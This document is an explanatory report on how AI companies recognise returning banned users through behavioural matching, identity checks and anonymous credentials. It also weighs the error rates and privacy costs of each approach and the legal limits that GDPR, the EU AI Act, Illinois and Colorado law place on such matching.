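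A Kenyan case is closer to the problem of a lone offender who returns. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity by a returning offender on OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to an account that one person used to write political posts. The person asked for exactly 50 posts at a time and used the same template, word for word, for political posts and shop advertisements. Reusing a template like this can link accounts even when the subject changes, provided nobody else uses it.

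These are only the returns the companies noticed. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account shows that they miss some, and nobody outside the companies knows how many.

### A correct link may not show who is responsible

The Russian drone case shows the value and the risk of linking accounts. The team was building software for drones that could choose and attack targets without human approval, but eight of its nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. A search for prompts about weapons would have missed those eight. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the team. That was reasonable if the same people used all nine, but if some belonged to colleagues who did only civilian work, they lost their accounts because of someone else's project.

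People working in an operation may also be its victims. In the Cambodian scam network, OpenAI found conversations that mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, as well as records of workers' debts and fines. Some of the people typing the scam messages may have been trafficked and forced to do it. OpenAI said it could not determine each person's circumstances.

Some people may not know that they are working for an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives appeared to control. The centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently did the research in good faith, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. If one of these recruits used a chatbot for the work, the provider could correctly link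 the account to the operation but misjudge the person's intentions.

### What Wikipedia can measure and AI companies don't publish

Niverthi and colleagues collected pairs of Wikipedia accounts known to belong to the same ban evader. Researchers can test a matching program on these pairs by hiding the links and counting how many the program recovers and how often it pairs unrelated accounts. Wikipedia's edit histories are also public, so other people can examine both accounts and dispute a match.

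An AI company could run a similar test on its own bans by taking accounts that payment records already link, hiding those records, and checking whether it can find the same links from behaviour alone among thousands of unrelated accounts. It would need to stop large operations from dominating the score. If the test included the 406 pairs from Bangladesh and one pair from each of 100 lone returners, a program that recognised only the Bangladeshi script would find 80% of the pairs but no lone returners.

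No AI company appears to have published a test like this, or any error rate for linking accounts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the nearest figure, a false positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's distillation classifiers. That rate applies to blocking requests, and a classifier could correctly recognise a request as distillation while the company attributed it to the wrong lab.

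The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new. In a separate analysis of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Such a sample is more likely to leave out accounts with short logs, where wrong links seem most likely.

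The companies' wording is also hard to turn into an error rate, because they don't give percentages for "likely" or "high confidence" in these reports. Conclusions described as "very likely" would be wrong one time in five if the phrase means 80%, but only one time in twenty if it means 95%.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence, such as the websites and social media posts that the companies list. In one case, Anthropic's description of a commercial surveillance product closely matched a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had reported on three years earlier. Evidence like this can confirm that an operation existed. But outsiders can't see the account records or conversation logs, so they can't check whether every account the company banned belonged to the operation.

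## Can behaviour do the work of an identity check?

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users for government ID. Behavioural matching can serve only some of the purposes of an identity check, but a provider that could recognise banned users by their behaviour might not need to ask for ID.

### Who has to show a document

In April 2025, OpenAI began checking the identity of organisations that wanted its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, also cover individuals, who may have to verify their identity before using certain products, features or models. They need an original photo ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. A business gives its legal name and address, which OpenAI may compare with official registers. Each person can verify only one account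 or organisation. Anyone who fails verification keeps their existing access.

Anthropic may ask people to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. It accepts only physical identity documents and may also ask for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images, but Anthropic can view them when, for example, it reviews an appeal. The data can include the ID number, date of birth and a template of the person's facial geometry, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

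Behaviour often determines who has to show an identity document. In April 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said its identity checks applied to a few cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude*, 2026). In June, another spokesperson said the check gave users a way to appeal if Anthropic had flagged but not banned them (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). Neither spokesperson said that Anthropic compares these users' habits with those of banned users. The flags could come from the content of prompts, or from network and payment records.

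Some identity checks give people more access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on Claude for security professionals who have verified themselves or their organisation. Most of them must still let Anthropic keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. OpenAI considers an individual's identity-verification status and hardware security keys for its own cybersecurity programme, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

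Google may ask for a government ID or credit card before it shows someone age-restricted content, and it can require a verified age of 18 for AI Studio, its tool for developers. These checks verify age and don't limit a person to one account.

### Suspensions after users showed Russian documents

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) says that users there began reporting blocked accounts on 1 October 2026, and that Anthropic cited suspicious signals in its letters to them. Later that month, people outside Russia complained too. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, who lost a paid account immediately after uploading a Russian passport. People with Russian documents in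 Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems.

Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report on 29 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had still not addressed the complaints, and that no independently verified evidence showed that nationality alone was the cause.

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are in an unsupported country, companies registered there, those companies' employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled from there. The rules don't mention citizenship, and a passport doesn't show where its holder lives or works. If Anthropic did ban people for having a Russian passport, it used citizenship as a poor substitute for the criteria in its rules.

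But if Anthropic asked these users for documents because it had already flagged them, it may have banned them for whatever had raised the flag rather than for their passports. One user in Georgia posted a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" that its staff had reviewed. Anthropic has also listed opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, so someone who signed up in Russia and then moved to New Zealand could lose their account.

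The users say they were banned immediately after uploading their passports, which suggests that the passports led to the bans. But an automated system could have waited for the check to finish before acting on earlier signals. Some users with Chinese passports passed, although Claude isn't available in China either, which is evidence against a simple rule based on nationality. The complaints aren't enough to show which explanation is right, because people who pass a check rarely post about it.

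### Which jobs can matching take over?

| Job | Identity check | Behavioural matching |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a name | Yes, if the document is genuine and the user's own | No, unless the matching record already has a name |
| Limiting people to one account | Yes, if the provider checks every account | No, because it would produce too many false matches |
| Confirming eligibility | Age and citizenship, but not employer or current location | Hints only, such as language and working hours |
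| Deterring misuse beforehand | Probably, because the provider has the user's name | Little, especially for a first offence |
| Noticing that an account has changed hands | Only if the provider repeats the check | Yes, if the earlier user left enough history |
| Recognising a returning user | Only if the provider can connect the document to the banned account | Sometimes, with many errors |

A provider that used behaviour to limit each person to one account would have to compare every account with every other. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even one false match per billion comparisons would produce about 500 false matches. Document numbers are much easier to compare, but someone with both a passport and a driving licence could still verify two accounts unless the provider also compared names, birth dates or faces.

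Behaviour is also a poor guide to eligibility, since a Russian speaker in Tbilisi may write in the same language and at the same hours as someone in Samara, Russia. Nor can behaviour reveal who owns a company. Ownership matters to Anthropic because it fears that companies controlled from China could use Claude to develop their own AI, as its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains.

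A provider can use identity checks to recognise a returning user only if it has identity records for both the old and new accounts. If it bans an account without having checked the owner's identity, and the owner then verifies a new account with a genuine passport, the provider learns a name but has no document from the banned account to compare it with. A provider that checked a random 10% of accounts before banning any, and a random 10% of new accounts, would have documents from both accounts in only 1% of returns. Checking suspicious accounts first would raise that share, and the name on an old payment record could sometimes substitute for a missing document.

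Neither behavioural matching nor an identity check can recognise a new offender as dangerous. Someone making a first attempt at ransomware has no banned account to match, and checking their passport would not reveal their plans. A provider can detect the request by monitoring content, without knowing who sent it. An identity check gives investigators a name to use afterwards, which may deter some people. Behavioural matching could deter people who have already lost an account, if they know about it and believe it works. No AI company appears to have published a measurement of either deterrent effect.

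#### When someone sells or lends an account

An identity check shows who was present when the provider made it. If the owner later sells the account, the provider has the seller's real name but not the buyer's.

There is some evidence of a market for accounts. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that fraudsters were selling fake Claude accounts to Russians, who overpaid with no guarantee that the accounts would work. The article doesn't show how many people sell genuine, verified accounts.

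OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden changes in activity, and unusually many simultaneous sessions. These signs could reveal that an account has been stolen, sold or shared among friends, although a holiday or a new project might produce similar signs.

How well behaviour reveals that an account has been sold depends on how long the seller used it first. If the seller used it for a year, the provider can compare the buyer's behaviour with a long history. But if someone verifies an account on Monday and sells it on Tuesday, the provider has almost no history to compare, and most of the account's activity soon comes from the buyer. Requiring a second selfie would detect such a sale more reliably, unless the seller agreed to take that one too. A hardware security key makes an account harder to steal remotely, but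 a willing seller can post the key to the buyer.

The providers therefore have good reason to use both behavioural matching and selfie checks. A sudden change in a user's behaviour could prompt a new selfie check, so the provider wouldn't have to ban people on a doubtful match or ask everyone for another selfie every week.

### The case for replacing documents

Supporters of behavioural matching can argue that a provider already has the logs, whereas an identity check creates a new collection of passport scans and face images that someone could steal. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files were found to be accessible in a security incident involving Persona, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

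Matching creates sensitive data too, because the provider has to keep banned users' logs, or embeddings made from them, for as long as it wants to recognise those users. A stolen embedding is less immediately useful to a fraudster than a stolen passport, but people can replace a passport more easily than they can change how they write.

Matching would also help people who don't have the right identity documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject digital IDs, temporary paper licences and expired documents, and OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and territories. A refugee whose passport has expired may fail the identity check even if they have never misused an AI system. A provider that relied only on behaviour could give this person access and act only if misuse occurred.

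However, matching could treat some groups worse than others. If a banned user wrote in a language that few other customers use, honest speakers of that language might look similar to the banned user. The provider would have to measure the error rate of matching separately for each group, including small groups for which it has little data.

As a compromise, the provider could use matching to decide whom to ask for documents. In the earlier example of a million new accounts, using the shortlist and one prompt per account would leave only about 90 people to ask, but the provider would miss 458 of the 500 returning users. Even the 42 it flagged would pass the check unless the provider had a name or document for the accounts they had lost.

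### The case for keeping documents

A person knows when an identity check happens and can refuse it. Behavioural matching can happen without the user's knowledge, and it has to include people nobody suspects, because the provider can't know in advance which new account belongs to a banned user. Privacy advocates could reasonably prefer a single request for a document to constant covert matching.

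However, showing a document doesn't end the monitoring. Anthropic monitors use to enforce its policy whether or not someone has verified their identity, and its cybersecurity programme combines verification with data retention. The more realistic choice is between monitoring content alone and also comparing users' habits. A provider could reduce the extra intrusion by comparing only new accounts, and only with accounts it banned for serious misuse, then deleting the embeddings of new accounts that don't match.

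Opponents can also point out that users can't see or correct a mistaken behavioural match. If a passport photo is blurry, the user can take another, but someone whose phrasing resembles a banned user's may receive only a notice that they broke the rules. They can't find the mistake without knowing which account they matched, and the provider can't show them another customer's conversations.

Identity checks can be just as opaque. OpenAI won't give additional details about a decision, and its staff can't override the result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that they failed a check for the company's cybersecurity programme after passing it earlier, and never learned why. The Russian users had the same difficulty.

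An identity document may also be no defence against a false behavioural match. Suppose a provider accuses Ana of being a banned user it knows only as "user4821". Ana's passport proves who she is, but not that she never used that account. It clears her only if the provider knows who did, or if she has other evidence, such as proof that she was somewhere else when that person logged in. A provider that offers an identity check as an appeal against a behavioural match should explain what the document is supposed to disprove.

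### Anonymous credentials

A provider could instead limit each person's access without learning who they are. An issuer checks each person once, then gives them a digital credential that they can use without revealing their name. One version relies on a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign something without seeing it. Here is how it works, with unrealistically small numbers:

1. The issuer, perhaps a government office, checks Maria's passport. It has published the numbers 33 and 3, which anyone can use to test its signatures, and keeps the number 7 secret.
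2. Maria's phone chooses 31 as the serial number of a token. To disguise it, the phone picks a random number, 2, and calculates 31 × 2³ = 248. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 17, which the phone sends to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs by raising 17 to its secret power, 7, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 8.
4. Maria's phone removes the disguise by dividing 8 by 2. Her token now consists of the serial number 31 and the signature 4.
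5. The AI service checks that 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. It does, so the issuer must have signed the token. The service records the serial number so that nobody can spend the token again.

The issuer knows Maria's name but saw only 17 and 8, while the service saw only 31 and 4. A different random number would have turned a different serial number into the same 17, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed for her. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the secret power.

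The timing can still reveal Maria's identity. If only one person collects a token at 2:00 and someone spends one at 2:01, the issuer and the service could compare records and guess that it was the same person. Collecting tokens in batches and spending them later makes this harder.

Claude's age checks already keep identity documents separate from the service to some extent. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a company called Yoti checks the user's age and deletes the documents and images, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. But Anthropic can link the conversations on the account that the result applies to, so the user isn't anonymous in the way that Maria is.

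#### What happens to bans?

With single-use tokens, a provider can end a conversation but can't ban the person, because their next token looks like anyone else's. The issuer could limit the damage by giving each person, say, 100 tokens a month, but someone whose conversation was ended would still have the rest of that month's tokens and another 100 the month after.

A different design makes bans possible. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each issuer give a person at most one credential, which their device uses to create a separate pseudonym for each service. The device could do this by combining a secret number in the credential with the service's name. It would then send the resulting code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.

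Maria would therefore have the same code every time she visited one AI company but a different code at another. If the first company banned her code, she couldn't return by changing her email address, card or writing style. The credential could keep banned users out better than behavioural matching or today's partial identity checks, provided the service required it for every account.

The ban would be only as strong as the limit on how many credentials each person can get. If Maria could get one from each of three issuers, she would have three codes at the same company. If she claimed to have lost her phone, the issuer would have to cancel the old credential or restore the same secret, since a new one would give her a new code. She could also borrow or buy somebody else's credential, just as people can with accounts. A wrongful ban would also be harder to escape than it is now.

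#### What happens to investigations?

If police asked about a banned code, the AI company could hand over the conversations held under it but not the user's name. The issuer could list everyone it had checked but couldn't say which of them used the code. Investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as a payment or something the user had revealed in a conversation.

Each credential could also carry an encrypted name that only a court, or several organisations acting together, could decrypt. That would help in the most serious cases, but everybody's anonymity would then depend on who held the keys and when they agreed to use them. Designers would have to decide whether to include the names before issuing credentials, because they couldn't easily add them to old conversations.

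### Services that hide the user from the provider

People can already hide their identity from an AI company without a personhood credential. Services such as OpenAnonymity offer what Pham and colleagues call "unlinkable inference". A user buys credits, possibly anonymously, and sends prompts through a proxy. The proxy removes the network address and other identifying metadata, and may reword the prompts before passing them on.

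The credits these services sell show that somebody paid, but unlike personhood credentials, they don't limit each person to one account. A banned user could buy more credits. If the AI company blocked the proxy, everyone else who used it would lose access too. The proxy itself could ban the person only if it could link their purchases or prompts, which would weaken the anonymity it sells. A personhood credential could let the proxy enforce a ban without knowing the customer's name.

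The user also has to trust the proxy to delete its records, because nothing in this arrangement proves that it does. Cryptographic methods can hide even the prompts, but Pham and colleagues consider them too slow for normal use. Secure hardware can also hide prompts, though only with certain models or providers.

The provider can also recognise some people by what they type, even if they use a proxy. In one example from WildChat, Pham and colleagues' program linked two conversations the same user had five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates.

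## What does the law allow, and what can a wrongly matched user do?

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company may recognise banned users by how they write. In the European Union, such a case would depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about any identified or identifiable person. In the United States, it would depend mostly on state law.

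### Are pseudonymous logs personal data?

Interaction logs are usually personal data, even when the account name is made up. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It labelled each comment with a random code that only the Board could connect to a name, and sent 1,104 of the comments to the advisory company Deloitte.

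The court held that the comments were personal data for the Board, because it had the key. For Deloitte they might not be, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The court rejected the argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, that the comments were personal data for everybody as long as the key existed somewhere. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but EU courts interpret its definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

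An AI company is usually in the Board's position, since it holds the email addresses and payment records that go with its logs. A company that receives API requests labelled only with a developer's user codes is closer to Deloitte's position. But if it builds a program that matches those requests to accounts it knows, it gains another way to identify the people behind them.

The same reasoning affects companies that remove names from chat logs and then share them. The Court of Justice asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a means of identification, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. Lermen and colleagues' attempts to name Hacker News users cost between $1 and $4 each, so it is now harder for companies to argue that identification would take too much effort. Vamosi and colleagues also warn that a browsing record can match a known person merely because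 the behaviour is similar, even if the two datasets share no data points.

The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), adds that the Board should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. An AI company that sends logs to an outside firm for matching would presumably have the same duty to its users.

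#### Has the definition changed since?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Data that could identify someone would not always have counted as personal data. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged legislators to reject this change, arguing that it conflicted with the court's case law and would weaken people's protection.

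The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and negotiations can't begin until it does. The existing definition therefore still applies.

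### Is a prompt embedding biometric data?

*Chapter I General provisions* of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing, relates to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", and allows or confirms their unique identification. *Key data protection concepts*, guidance on this definition from the UK regulator, the ICO, gives the way someone types as an example of a behavioural characteristic.

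A stricter rule, Article 9, prohibits companies from using biometric data to identify someone uniquely, except in a few situations. Whether it applies therefore depends on a provider's purpose as well as its technology.

There is a good argument that Article 9 covers an embedding made to recognise a banned user. The definition of biometric data includes behaviour, and choosing words or correcting a chatbot is behaviour. According to Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, a characteristic becomes biometric data through technical processing. A prompt in a log therefore wouldn't qualify by itself, but an embedding designed to distinguish the prompt's author from other people might. If identifying someone uniquely means distinguishing them from everyone else in a group, the provider doesn't need to know their name.

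The counterargument is that prompts rarely identify anyone uniquely. *Behavioural characteristics as an object of personal data protection* argues that digital behavioural data generally don't allow stable and unequivocal identification. The tests on WildChat support this, since most matches across a whole service would be wrong at a lenient threshold. An embedding may also represent a project or several people sharing an account.

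In the browsing studies, a day's browsing sometimes came close to identifying one person and sometimes left thousands of candidates. If prompts vary as much in how closely they identify people, the same program could produce biometric data about one user and ordinary personal data about another.

A provider that argues its program is too inaccurate to fall under Article 9 also weakens its case for using the program, because it would be telling a regulator that a match doesn't identify anyone while telling a user that the match justifies a ban. Typing rhythm recorded to recognise someone very probably falls under Article 9. An embedding trained to recognise authors probably does too if it works well, but a general-purpose embedding used to find copied text probably doesn't.

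### What grounds could a provider rely on?

A provider whose matching falls outside Article 9 can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, but only for processing that is strictly necessary. The provider must also weigh its interest against the user's rights.

On this basis, a provider could fairly easily defend comparing new accounts with those banned for building ransomware, especially if it deletes the embeddings that don't match. Keeping a behavioural profile of every customer in case one is banned later would be much harder to defend. The provider would also have to show that a less intrusive method, such as comparing payment records or searching for copied text, would not work nearly as well.

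If Article 9 applies, legitimate interests are not enough. The law firm William Fry describes concerns that even using behavioural biometrics to detect fraud may lack a legal basis under that article. Explicit consent is one exception, but people returning after a ban would refuse it, and consent isn't freely given if a user must agree or lose the service. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, which a company can't create.

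The Digital Omnibus might add an exception for biometric verification. If the exception resembles a draft described by Agence Europe, it would apply only when users decide when and how a company uses their biometric data, and the company has no technical means of reading the data in decrypted form. Those conditions suit someone who unlocks an account with their face, but a provider that secretly searches its logs for a banned user would meet neither.

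#### Bans without a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A decision that relies on Article 9 data requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

Losing an account that runs a small company's software might be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though losing a chatbot used for recipes probably isn't. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in the decisions. An AI company couldn't avoid the article by having an employee approve every match above a threshold. The reviewer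 would need to see the conversations, know how often the matching program is wrong, and have the power to reject the match.

The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22. A first compromise among the member states dropped several parts of the package that *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls among the most dangerous. EDRi still wants legislators to reject the whole package. The later draft that Agence Europe describes states that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

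### Does the AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it leaves out the requirement of unique identification. This removes the main objection to treating prompt embeddings as biometric, although the Act's preamble says the two definitions should be read together.

The Act defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of physical, physiological, behavioural or psychological features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database. The preamble gives keystroke characteristics as an example of such features. Searching a gallery of banned users fits this definition fairly well, and a method like UMA, which estimates personality traits from a user's words, might count as using psychological features. A provider could reply that matching a user to a banned account with no name attached doesn't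 establish anyone's identity. Checking whether an account still has its usual user is a one-to-one comparison, which the Act calls biometric verification and regulates more lightly.

Biometric identification without a person's active involvement, typically at a distance, can be "high-risk" under the Act, and high-risk systems must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. But according to the preamble, systems intended solely for cybersecurity or for protecting personal data shouldn't count as high-risk. A program that searches only for returning ransomware developers could plausibly claim this exemption, though its claim would be weaker if it also looked for spammers or customers in unsupported countries. The Act's restrictions on live biometric identification by police concern physical public spaces, so they don't affect chat logs.

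### Illinois and Colorado

The best-known biometric privacy law in the US, Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a biometric identifier and lets people sue companies that don't. But the Act counts only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry as biometric identifiers. It doesn't list typing rhythm or prompt embeddings, and it expressly excludes writing samples, though its drafters may have been thinking of handwriting.

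Colorado added biometric rules to its privacy law in 2024, and they took effect in July 2025. The identifiers they cover include unique biological, physical or behavioural patterns, so typing rhythm could qualify, and so could a writing style if it is distinctive enough. Companies must tell people what they collect and why, and they normally need consent, but the law doesn't prevent them from taking necessary and proportionate steps against fraud, security incidents and illegal activity. Only the state's attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the law, so a wrongly matched user can't sue under it.

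| Data used to recognise someone | GDPR Article 9 | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan from a selfie | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Typing rhythm | Very probably covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Prompt embedding | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed |

In Illinois, a provider therefore takes on more legal risk by asking a suspect for a selfie than by comparing the suspect's prompts with those of banned users, even though the suspect knows about the selfie and can refuse.

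### How could a user challenge a match?

Someone in the EU can ask a provider for a copy of their data, have a false link corrected, complain to a regulator, and claim compensation for harm. If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, they can usually demand human review and are entitled to meaningful information about how the decision was made. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain how it used the person's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court decides how much it must disclose.

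The provider can't show the user the banned person's conversations, but it can still give useful reasons for the match. For example, it could write that 14 of the user's 40 conversations open with the same unusual instruction that the banned person used. The user could then reply that they copied the instruction from a public forum and send a link.

The user's own logs may also clear them, for instance by showing that they were chatting in Lisbon while the banned person was chatting in Toronto. But this only works if the logs still exist. The GDPR lets people ask a company to keep data it would otherwise delete if they need it for a legal claim, so a wrongly matched user should ask at once.

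In the US, no general federal law gives users an equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals against bans, but an appeal is of limited use to someone who doesn't know that the provider matched them to another account.

#### Mistaken bans at Meta

Mistaken bans on Facebook and Instagram show how appeals can fail, although these cases didn't involve matching people by their habits. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review of the decision.

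More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta said its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times had raised with it. The percentage doesn't show how many people lose accounts by mistake. For example, if human staff would have wrongly banned 100,000 people, the new tools would still wrongly ban 87,000.

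In a case closer to misuse attribution, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, but these could prove that she owned the accounts, not who had used them. Meta restored the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. Behavioural evidence of the takeover might have helped her.

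Hanson's business was in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires social networks to give reasons for suspending an account. All but the smallest networks must also have qualified staff supervise how complaints are handled, and not rely solely on automation. This second requirement may not cover a private chatbot, because it applies to services that spread users' content to the public.

### Who is more likely to be wrongly matched?

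The best evidence on wrong matches concerns people whose writing is formulaic. UMA's mistaken matches on WildChat often involved technical or legal questions. A nurse who pastes in a hospital's standard wording, or a programmer who sends mostly error messages, leaves few personal writing habits to compare. But this evidence comes from one public log, and nobody has published false acceptance rates for different groups of a provider's customers.

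WildChat also provides some evidence that shared connections cause different people to be mistaken for one another. People who share an account or a computer plausibly face a higher risk of false matches, though this is conjecture. If a provider bans one brother, the other may open an account on the same laptop, write in the same language, and ask about the same school. The device record and the prompts would then appear to confirm each other, though both similarities come from the brothers living in the same house.

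It is unclear whether writing in a second language makes a user more likely to be wrongly matched. Such users may be easier to confuse with each other if they use a smaller vocabulary and more stock phrases, or easier to tell apart if they make unusual mistakes. A program trained mostly on native speakers' writing might treat a mistake common among Polish speakers as one person's habit, and so confuse Polish users with each other but rarely with anyone else.

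An average error rate could hide such a problem. Suppose a million innocent people open accounts, and 50,000 of them belong to a group whose members write alike. If the program wrongly matches 10.5% of this group but only 0.5% of everyone else, its overall FAR is 1%. It would wrongly match 5,250 people in the group and 4,750 of the other 950,000, so more than half of the people wrongly matched would come from a group that makes up 5% of users.

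Even a fair threshold could produce unequal results if the gallery is unbalanced. If a provider has banned many Russian-language accounts and few Portuguese ones, the gallery holds more accounts that an innocent Russian speaker could be mistaken for. The provider could limit this by setting a separate threshold for each language, but some groups may be too small to test one properly. If a test on 200 innocent users produced no false matches, their group's FAR could still be as high as 1.5%.
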